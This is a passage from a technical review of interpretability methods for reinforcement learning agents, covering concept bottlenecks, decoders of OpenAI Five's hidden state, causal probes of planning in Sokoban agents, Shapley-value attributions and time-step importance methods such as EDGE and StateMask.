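Some designs let the policy use information outside the concepts it reports. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of robots to play tag using concepts such as which opponent to chase and whether it was within range. One version passes only the concepts to the action layers. Another adds a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers for anything the concepts leave out. If the residual contains the right information, the policy may not need the concepts, so a wrong concept can be harmless and a correct one can be irrelevant.

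Zabounidis and colleagues try to keep concept information out of the residual by removing correlations between the residual and the concepts. This blocks simple overlaps, but two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They often remove the correlations only partially, because full removal made training less stable. They expect explanations to become less informative as the residual grows, but leave a full test to later work.

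Researchers can directly measure the size of a concept's effect in policies that choose from a fixed set of concepts. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of clusters and picks its move from the cluster. In 500 positions, the researchers replaced the assigned cluster with each of five alternatives, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials, so the clusters clearly help determine the moves. The agent discovered the clusters without human labels, so a name such as "defending the corner" would need a separate test.

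An experimenter could apply the substitution test to ESP without building a new agent. Lin and colleagues already estimated the true accumulated quantities by simulation when they measured prediction error. Feeding those numbers into the combiner in place of the agent's predictions would show whether the agent keeps its preferences. Tiny differences might change choices between nearly equal actions, so the informative cases are those where the agent has a clear preference and its predictions are accurate. If many of those choices changed, the combiner would be relying on something in the predictions that their labels do not describe.

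## Reading plans from the agent's hidden state

Most agents don't make labelled predictions that an experimenter could replace, but many have a memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next, and these numbers may already contain information about what the agent will do a minute later. Some explanation heads are decoders, which take the hidden state as input and output something people can read, such as "will attack the top tower". As with any head beside a policy, the question is whether the agent uses the information that the decoder extracts. Researchers left that question open for OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and answered much of it for an agent that plays a small puzzle game.

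### Forecasts from OpenAI Five's memory

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base, which towers protect. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, runs a copy of the same network for each hero, and each copy has its own hidden state. The network chooses one basic action at a time and has no component designed to store a plan. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) therefore ask in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* whether a hero attacking a tower plans to destroy it or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

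The researchers used small networks that read the agent's hidden state to predict which enemy buildings its hero will help destroy, where the hero will go, whether it will soon kill or die, how its wealth will rank within the team and whether the team will win.

Most of these events happen too late to provide ordinary training labels. OpenAI Five learns from slices of play 34 seconds long (256 time steps), and a slice often ends well before the tower falls. Raiman and colleagues filled the gap with the decoder's own predictions, much as a critic learns from its estimate for the next state. Within a slice, they calculate the label y backwards from the event:

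y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and gets smaller the longer the tower will remain standing. If the slice ends before the tower falls, the decoder's prediction at that point serves as the final label.

Suppose a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins. The right label for the first step is 0.61, and the right label for the last step, 34 seconds in, is 0.81. If the decoder outputs 0.81 at the last step, discounting it over 256 steps gives 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.61. The first step gets the right label even though the slice never shows the tower falling. For rewards such as kills, each step's label is its own reward plus the discounted label of the next step (y_t = γ y_{t+1} + x_t). The win predictor uses no discount. In the last slice, its label is the result of the game,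 and in every other slice, its label is its own prediction at the end of that slice.

A stop-gradient prevents training these decoders from changing the agent, except in the case of the win predictor. Berner and colleagues write that the win predictor sends gradients into the main network "for historical reasons", with a very small weight, so it may have altered the agent slightly. Two of the outputs also influence the game through other programs. A script uses the wealth ranking to decide which heroes buy items for the whole team, and a drafting program uses the win predictions to pick heroes before the game. The predictions about towers, deaths and locations don't influence the agent's actions in this way.

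Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They measured recall, which is the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and F1, which combines recall with the share of predictions that came true. They also compared decoders for versions of the agent saved at different points in training. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until version 56,000. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct predictions earlier. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

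### Forecasts that need no plan

The predictions about the enemy are a reason to doubt that conclusion. A hero can't be planning the other team's attack, yet its hidden state contains enough information to forecast one. The same could be true of its own team's attacks. A damaged tower with three heroes beside it and no defenders will probably fall, whatever the heroes are planning. A decoder with several layers can compute this from facts in the hidden state, even if the policy never combines them that way. A control decoder trained only on the policy's inputs would show how well the visible game alone predicts these attacks, but Raiman and colleagues do not report one.

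The win predictions don't depend on the agent having chosen the moves. Berner and colleagues replayed OpenAI Five's first game against the world champions through a second agent, which they had trained from scratch. The second agent's win predictions came to resemble OpenAI Five's as its training progressed, although it had not played the game.

The tower predictions are harder to interpret. In the same game, the prediction that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but a good commentator would also have lowered the forecast then, just from watching the game.

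In another scene, the decoder predicted that a hero would die. The hero fled, and the predicted risk of death fell as it narrowly escaped. Raiman and colleagues say that such predictions help explain the reasoning behind an action. A danger signal in the hidden state may have made the hero flee, or the policy may retreat whenever enemies are close and health is low, with the decoder estimating the risk of death from the same facts. The screen would look identical in both cases. The hero's survival doesn't rule out the first explanation, since a mistaken expectation of death could still have made it run. Telling the two apart would require reducing the danger signal, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone, and seeing whether the hero stayed to fight. Raiman and colleagues did not run this test.

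Networks can store information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes language networks trained on tasks that did not require a certain property of the text. Probes could still read that property well above chance, even when the researchers had distributed it as random noise. Smaller networks kept less of this information but did the main task equally well. OpenAI Five's hidden state comes from a layer of 4,096 units, so it could hold many facts that the policy doesn't use.

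Other research on language models distinguishes between whether information can be read from a model and whether the model uses it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured the effect on its output. How well a probe could read the property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. Similarly, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about the future may be present because it helps with the current prediction, not because the model is carrying out a plan.

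### Finding a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares several Sokoban agents. One, MuZero, searches through possible moves with a learned model of the game. Giving a predictor MuZero's search results raised its success at forecasting all of the next five actions from 40% to 87%. Another agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no such model or search procedure. Giving the predictor DRC's hidden state improved its forecasts only moderately, and the paper leaves open whether that state held a plan or just a more convenient description of the board.

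Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. The agent's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these numbers three times before each move.

The researchers guessed that the agent might plan by marking squares. For each square, they defined two facts about the future:

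- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

They then fitted linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers. F1 scores for the four directions were 0.91 to 0.93 for box pushes in the second layer and 0.80 to 0.84 for the agent's own steps in the third. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored 0 for three of the four directions and no more than 0.31 for the fourth.

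That baseline is weak, because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about a route. A fairer comparison gave both kinds of probe a block of nine squares. The raw-board probes then scored 0.33 to 0.42 for the directions, against 0.85 to 0.94 for probes on the agent's memory. The agent's network had therefore computed information that a linear probe could not extract from the raw board, though a more powerful predictor might still forecast the moves from the board.

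Reading all the squares together produced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the agent was still working. In one level, the probe first showed a short route through a corridor that would have trapped the agent, then, a few updates later, a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded routes predicted its later behavior better. A single reading can therefore show a route that the agent soon abandons.

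The probes also failed when Bush and colleagues guessed the wrong format for the plan. The researchers tried to read the agent's action one to ten steps ahead directly from its whole memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights, but they predicted the action only slightly better from the memory than from the raw board. An explanation head trained to predict the "action in five steps" could have missed a plan that the agent held in another form.

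### Writing a different plan

Experimenters can show that an agent uses its hidden state by damaging that state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the hidden state from a successful run. When the researchers randomised the parts of that state that their analysis had identified as important, the agents again needed about 250. The agents clearly used those parts, but this doesn't establish what the parts represented. Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test by writing a chosen route into the hidden state and checking whether the agent followed it.

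Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each answer it can give. Adding the weights for "down" to a square's numbers, g, makes the probe more likely to read "down" there:

g′ = g + w

If the agent uses the same information, its route should change too. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it had the same choice when pushing one box to a target. Without interference, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off along it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

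The control edits used vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates are averages over five trained and five random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

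The random vectors are an important control because an edit can change behavior just by disrupting the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a general requirement that an edit change the intended information without corrupting the rest. In Sokoban, random vectors often made the agent take the long route, and their success rates for the agent's path varied widely (standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points). Some of the trained probes' success may therefore come from disrupting the agent's choice of the short route. The result for boxes in the first layer is the least convincing, since the gap is only 25 points. The gaps in the third layer are much too large for disruption alone to be a likely explanation.

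In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and marked only the start of the long route. The edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. The agent's path therefore seems to depend more on which squares the memory rules out. In another experiment, very weak and very strong edits both worked less well than moderate ones.

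In the second experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent play better. They used 200 new levels in which a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Without extra time before its first move, the agent always pushed the first box onto the nearby target, which blocked the corridor and made the level impossible. With extra time, it solved most of the levels. Bush and colleagues wrote into the agent's memory that it would step into the corridor, or that it would push the first box aside. When they edited suitable layers at suitable strengths, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed, which would be unlikely if the edits had only damaged the network.

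The results depended on the layer. In the second layer, writing the agent's step into the corridor worked very well, but writing the box's push did no better than writing random vectors. Yet probes read box pushes most accurately from that layer, so even within one agent, the best layer for reading a fact may not be the best one for changing it.

### How the network builds the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and examined the weights of a separately trained DRC network. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represented future movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

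The network builds a route by extending these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Squares with walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Other channels extract the next move from the finished route and pass it to the layers that select the action.

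Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by editing the network, and both edits changed the plan as the proposed mechanism implies. When they forced the values at certain walls to be positive, the network did not erase a blocked route and instead tried to plan through the wall. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes stayed active at the same time.

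The researchers also erased what the channels carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute their values from the observation. Erasing this from the 59 movement channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen movement channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

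They then tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 ordinary game situations by editing either the channels or the directions that probes had found.

| What they edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Probe directions | 82.5% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "probes find a predictive, not causal representation", because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is too strong for box movement, where the two methods did almost equally well. The difference is large for agent movement. Both agent-movement scores are low partly because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the other cases. The score of 20.7% is compatible with the success rates above 90% reported by Bush and colleagues,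 who edited whole routes in levels designed to offer a clear alternative.

Part of a stored plan may also have no influence on the current move. When two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, and the first push blocks it from the short-term channel until the first box has passed. A decoder could correctly report the later push as part of the plan during that time, but it would be wrong to read that report as the reason for the next step.

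### From the puzzle to other agents

Unlike the Dota 2 study, the Sokoban studies provide evidence that changing the decoded information changes what the agent does. They also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. The whole Sokoban board is visible, whereas a Dota 2 hero sees only part of the map and must remember where enemies were, so the agent's hidden state mixes these memories with any plans. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues warn that many agents won't store information in such separate places, or in a form that a linear probe can read.

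People also chose the concepts in advance. The interventions are evidence that the agent uses the two facts about squares that Bush and colleagues tested, but it may use others as well. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and could not interpret 21 of them. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks, all with the same design and trained on the same game.

Both teams studied finished agents, and Bush and colleagues fitted their probes after training. When they studied earlier versions of the agent, they fitted new probes for each one, because where the agent will go depends on its policy. A decoder trained beside the policy has to adjust as the policy changes. If it sits behind a stop-gradient, an experimenter could still test it the way Bush and colleagues tested their probes.

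No decoder trained beside a policy appears to have passed such a test in published work. The cooking agents whose estimates researchers overwrote don't count, because their policy had to act on those estimates. Another candidate is the decoder in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020). An agent explores a simulated room while the decoder, behind a stop-gradient, learns to answer questions such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" The researchers score the decoder by whether its answer is correct at the end of the episode.

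The agent earns 1 point for each object it visits for the first time, whatever the object's color. Some versions also learn to predict what they will see next, and storing colors helps with that prediction but not with earning points. The decoder could name the chair's color perfectly even if color had no effect on where the agent went.

Testing OpenAI Five's decoders would be harder than testing the Sokoban probes. The decoders have several layers, so there is no single list of weights to add to the hidden state. An experimenter could search for a small change to the hidden state that makes the decoder output "will attack the top tower" and then watch where the hero goes. But the search might find a change that only exploits the decoder's errors. If the hero's path did not change, the experimenter would not know whether the policy does not use information about the tower or the edit had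 not changed that information.

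## Attributing actions and value to features and time steps

Changing an agent's inputs is easier than editing its hidden state, because people already know what the inputs stand for. Attribution methods hide some inputs, measure how much the agent's action or value changes, and give each input a share of the credit. For the robot in the lamp rooms, the output might be "door: 0.4, lamp: 0". Other methods give credit to time steps by making the agent act at random briefly and measuring the change in its final reward.

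### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Credit is hard to divide when inputs work together. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two parties can pass a vote, but none can alone. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses this example to introduce the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution over all joining orders, as in the loan example. Each party gets a third of the credit, because the small party turns a losing group into a winning one as often as each large party does.

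For an agent, the members are the n inputs, also called features, and v(C) is the result when only the inputs in the set C are visible. The credit for input i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of C come before i. With two inputs, each input's credit is the average of its effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second.

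The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies four conditions. The credits add up to the difference between v with every input seen and v with none seen. Inputs that always have the same effect get the same credit, and an input that never has an effect gets none. If v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

These conditions do not specify v. A policy needs all its inputs to produce an action, so someone has to decide what the agent "would do" if it could see only some of them. Much of the disagreement about Shapley explanations concerns this choice.

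### Actions, returns and predictions

Beechey and colleagues' framework, called SVERL, has a separate v for each of three things an engineer might want to explain.

| What the credits explain | v(C), when only the inputs in C are visible |
|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of an action | The average probability of that action over visited states that match the current one on C |
| Outcome: the return the agent actually gets | The expected return if the agent uses those averaged probabilities in this state and its normal policy everywhere else |
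| Prediction: an estimate of the return | The average estimate over the same matching states |

The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. For behaviour, this is

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

where π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, and S_C = s_C restricts the average to states that match on C. For predictions, the value estimate replaces π.

In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car follows road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of the same length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The credits for the car's action and for the two kinds of return are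 as follows.

| Junction | Input | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Direction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First | Distance | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | Direction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Distance | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return, so the outcome credits are zero. At the second, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn at random and average 4 points. The sign adds 5 points, which the two inputs share. The prediction credits compare each junction's return with the average of 8.5.

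The difference between outcome and prediction matters when explaining an agent through its critic. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets zero credit for the prediction. Credit for the outcome is highest for the two opposing marks that the agent must block to avoid losing. Several earlier studies computed Shapley values for a value function, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading these as explanations of the agent's behaviour.

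### Crediting an input the policy never reads

The car in this example follows only the direction on each sign, yet the distance gets half the credit for every turn. The lamp rooms show how this happens. Suppose the door is on the left in half the rooms. The robot turns left 90% of the time when the door is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. Its policy never uses the lamp's position. With no inputs visible, the probability of a left turn is 0.5. In a room with the door on the left, it is 0.9, so there is a rise of 0.4 to divide among the inputs.

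If the lamp's position is random, seeing the lamp alone leaves the probability at 0.5. The door gets 0.4 and the lamp gets 0. If the lamp always stands beside the door, a lamp on the left reveals that the door is on the left too. The average over matching rooms is then 0.9, and each input gets

½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.2

This is *conditional* attribution, which SVERL uses by default. *Interventional* attribution, which Beechey and colleagues call marginal, fills in the hidden inputs with values drawn independently of the visible ones. When only the lamp is visible, this method is equally likely to place the door on either side.

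| | Lamp placed at random | Lamp beside the door, conditional | Lamp beside the door, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with only the door visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| v with only the lamp visible | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| v with both visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit for the door | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credit for the lamp | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The main argument for the interventional method is that it always assigns zero attribution to an input the policy doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues credit this argument to Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) and Janzing and colleagues (2020).

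The conditional formula averages only over states the agent visits, so it gives identical credits to any two policies that act identically in those states. A robot that follows the lamp and ignores the door would also get 0.2 for each. The interventional method would give that robot 0 for the door and 0.4 for the lamp, because its calculation includes inputs where the lamp and door are apart, as if someone had moved the lamp.

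Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method because independent draws can produce states that could never occur. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, independent draws could pair a guess with a clue that no hidden code would produce. The agent never trained on such a board, so its response to one may be meaningless. They also prove that, for an observer who sees only the inputs in C, the conditional average is the approximation to the policy with the lowest mean squared error. The credits therefore measure how much each input reveals about the agent's action. In the lamp rooms, for instance, an observer could predict the robot's turns from the lamp.

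Their other argument is that neural networks usually use every input to some degree, so few inputs should get exactly zero credit. This is less convincing, because an input with a slight influence would get little credit under the interventional method, whereas the conditional method can give half the credit to an input with no influence.

The objection about impossible states is more serious, but how much it matters depends on whether the mixed states could occur. Someone could move the lamp, so the robot might encounter the mixed rooms, and its behavior there is good evidence of what it follows. When the mixed states can't occur, neither method clearly shows what the policy used.

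Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind the agent's choices". The values are also easy to misread, as their earlier work shows. In a 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the credits for the two map coordinates in the Taxi game and published an interpretation of the swapped values. They later wrote that the discussion was not entirely wrong but had considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages.

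The credits are also hard to summarise. Under the conditional method, an input's credit for any action always averages zero over all the states the agent visits. In the lamp rooms, for example, the door's credit for turning left is positive when the door is on the left and equally negative when it is on the right.

### Training models to output the credits

Calculating exact Shapley values for an agent with 36 inputs requires averaging over many states for each of about 69 billion sets of inputs. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead introduces FastSVERL, which trains companion models to estimate the values. These models learn from the policy's outputs and don't affect its actions. Once trained, they can estimate the values for any state in a single pass.

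The first model estimates v. It receives a state in which a value that never occurs in the game replaces the hidden inputs, and it tries to reproduce the policy's action probability from what remains:

loss = E | π(s, a) − v̂(s, a, C) |²

The model can't match every target, because states that look the same on C may have different probabilities. Its best output is the average of those probabilities, which is the conditional v(C). In the lamp rooms, with both inputs hidden, the targets would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the model would learn 0.5. FastSVERL therefore tends to credit the lamp, as the conditional method does.

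The second model outputs one credit per input. Its training selects random sets of inputs and adjusts the credits so that, for each set, they add up to the change in v:

loss = E | v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in C} φ̂_i |²

Here ∅ is the empty set. Very small and very large sets appear more often than medium-sized ones, in proportions that make the Shapley values the solution, provided that the credits also add up to the full difference v(all) − v(∅). The network may not satisfy that condition by itself, so a correction spreads any gap equally:

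φ_i = φ̂_i + (1/n) [ v(all) − v(∅) − Σ_j φ̂_j ]

When the lamp always stands beside the door, each input alone raises v by 0.4, so the uncorrected model learns 0.4 for both. These add up to 0.8 instead of 0.4. The correction subtracts 0.2 from each, which gives the exact conditional value of 0.2 for each input.

Outcome explanations need another model, because hiding inputs in one state can change everything that follows. Each combination of a state and a set of hidden inputs gives a slightly different policy with its own expected return. FastSVERL trains one value network that takes the state and the set as extra inputs, instead of solving each case separately. The network can learn from new episodes or the agent's old ones.

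Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected credits are exact if v is correct, the network can represent the credits, and training finds the best solution. The guarantee covers only states that the policy visits. They have no such proof for the outcome model's estimate of v, because that estimate relies on deep reinforcement learning.

### A correct total with wrong shares

The correction makes the credits in every explanation sum to the required total, even when the individual credits are wrong. Suppose the lamp's position is random, so the right credits are 0.4 for the door and 0 for the lamp.

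| Model's output (door, lamp) | After the correction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the model gives most of the credit to the wrong input, but its total is right, so the correction changes nothing. In the third row, the lamp's credit is right and the door's is too low. Spreading the gap equally improves the door's credit but makes the lamp's wrong. If the target total is exact, the correction never increases the combined squared error, but it can make any single credit less accurate.

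As with reward parts, many different splits of the credit have the same total. Checking that the credits add up therefore tests only the correction formula. Finding a wrong share requires exact Shapley values or an experiment on the input itself.

### Errors against exact values

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL mainly on agents that play Mastermind. The smallest version has two-letter codes, two guesses, 8 inputs and 53 states, so they could compute exact values. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both estimates of v and for the final credits. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1, in a game where the total reward ranges from −2 to 1. Errors were also low in a version with 15 inputs and over 100,000 states, where they could compute exact values only for behaviour and predictions.

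Errors build up from one model to the next. A model trained on an estimated v was less accurate than one trained on the exact v, because it reproduced the errors in that estimate.

The largest version has 36 inputs, 81 possible guesses and at least 280 billion states. Nobody can compute exact credits for it, so the researchers report training losses instead. For behaviour, the loss settled at 0.0037 for the model of v and 0.0019 for the credits. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low loss for the credits shows only that they fit the estimated v. The loss also averages over all 81 guesses, most of which the agent almost never makes. If the agent always picked the same guess, a model of v that always output zero would have a loss of only about 0.012.

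These experiments do support the claim about computation. Training took roughly a million updates for the model of v and 700,000 to 800,000 for the credits, and these numbers changed little as the game grew from 24 to 36 inputs. In a separate grid task, the computation needed rose with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs.

When the agent can't collect new episodes, the explanation models have to learn from those it stored during training. Earlier versions of the policy produced much of that data, so it over-represents situations the finished agent rarely meets. FastSVERL adjusts for this by weighting each record by π(s, a) / π_old(s, a). If the finished policy takes an action 90% of the time and the old one took it 30% of the time, the record counts three times.

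In the smallest Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error in v but did not match the accuracy of new data. In a grid with seven states, the raw weights gave worse results than no weighting, while weights scaled to sum to 1 in each batch gave the best results from old data. Limiting extreme weights made the errors larger. The ratio is only a proxy for how much more often the finished agent visits a state, and no weighting can recover a state missing from the data.

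Beechey and Şimşek also trained a deep Q-network and its explanation models at the same time, varying how many updates the explanation models received for each update of the agent. With one or two updates, the error in the credits for predicted return spiked while the agent's performance was rising quickly. During these spikes, the explanations still reflected an earlier version of the agent. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low throughout.

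All the runs began with low errors, but only because the correct credits and the untrained explanation model's outputs were both close to zero. The correct credits were small because an untrained agent's value estimates hardly depend on its inputs. In the seven-state grid, extra updates made little difference to explanations of behaviour, possibly because the errors in these explanations were already small.

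Beechey and Şimşek also tried removing the model of v. For each set of visible inputs, they drew one matching state from the agent's experience and used the policy's output there as the training target. Single targets are noisy but correct on average. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. The method needs matching states, which become scarce in large games.

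### Finding the time steps that matter

An engineer who wants to know why an agent lost a game of Pong may not know which of the game's many steps to examine. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from a recording of its states and actions. A recurrent network summarises each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how data points relate to one another, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. The final prediction is a weighted sum over time steps, and each step's weight serves as its importance score.

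EDGE needs only recorded episodes, not access to the policy. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that the quality of such explanations depends on which episodes the researchers recorded. A time step can also predict the result without affecting it. For example, once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, the screen shows that the agent has lost the point, but no action can change that.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, replace this prediction with an experiment. Their mask network looks at each state and either lets the agent act normally or forces it to take a random action. It learns by reinforcement learning, using a variant of PPO, to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the total reward the same. In simplified form, it minimises

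| reward with the mask − reward without it | − w × (share of steps randomised)

The weight w sets how much the objective rewards randomising more steps. Without that term, the mask could solve the problem by never randomising any. A step's importance is the probability that the mask does not randomise it. StateMask keeps the policy fixed and treats it as part of the game, although the survey describes the mask as training in parallel with the policy.

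The absolute value matters when the agent plays badly, because random actions can then improve on its mistakes. A mask that only maximised reward would randomise the steps where the agent made those mistakes and label them unimportant. In tests on poorly trained agents, explanations from such a mask scored lower.

Across ten games, the masked agents' average reward differed from the original agents' by an average of 5.17% (range 0 to 14.98%). The mask therefore found steps it could safely randomise, but the remaining steps may not have been critical, since a mask that randomised very few steps would also preserve the reward.

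### Randomising the important steps

The fidelity test that Guo and colleagues introduced checks the steps marked as important. The researchers take the highest-ranked steps in a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let it finish the game normally. In EDGE, the score is

log(length of the run / length of the episode) − log(change in reward / largest possible change)

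and lower is better. Suppose the run covers 5% of an episode. If randomising it changes the reward by half the largest possible amount, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.5) = −2.3. If the reward changes by only 5% of that amount, the score is 0. StateMask reports its scores in the opposite direction, with higher being better.

EDGE scored better than four other methods on three games. StateMask then scored better than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in all ten games tested, whether the researchers selected the top 10, 20, 30 or 40% of steps. Each result covered 500 episodes, repeated three times.

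Both teams also used the explanations to attack the agents, by forcing random actions at the steps marked as important. The StateMask experiments randomised 10% of the steps, which changed the agents' win rates by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Highest state value | Largest gap between best and average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 |
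| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 |

StateMask caused the largest drop in every game, although its lead over the second-best method in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is within the variation between runs. The comparison lacks a baseline that picks steps at random, which would show how large a drop random actions cause at any 10% of steps.

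The results also depend on the set-up. Guo and colleagues reported that EDGE's steps cut the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35.1 points, compared with 2.6 here. Their attack was different, since they randomised 30 steps that were important across many winning episodes. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to treat either number as a property of the explanation.

Like deletion tests of saliency maps, these tests resemble one of the methods they compare, because StateMask also learns by randomising actions. The resemblance is reasonable if the only claim is that random actions at the marked steps would hurt the agent's performance.

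### Important steps and the reasons for actions

If a wrong turn at the junction would prevent the warehouse robot from charging, the trained mask will leave that step unmasked, whether the robot is heading for the charger or following the left-hand wall.

An action can also have a clear cause at a step that doesn't matter. At the first junction in the road-sign example, the sign determines which way the car turns, but both routes are equally long. A mask could randomise that turn without changing the return, so it would mark the step as unimportant.

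Redundancy causes another problem. If the robot has two chances to enter the charging room and needs only one, the mask can randomise either but not both, so chance may determine which one it marks as critical. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may also miss a helpful step and a harmful one whose effects on the reward cancel out.

Forty-one people watched videos of a game with the important steps highlighted and chose the method that best matched their intuition, which is a measure of plausibility. StateMask won 71% of the votes for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one.

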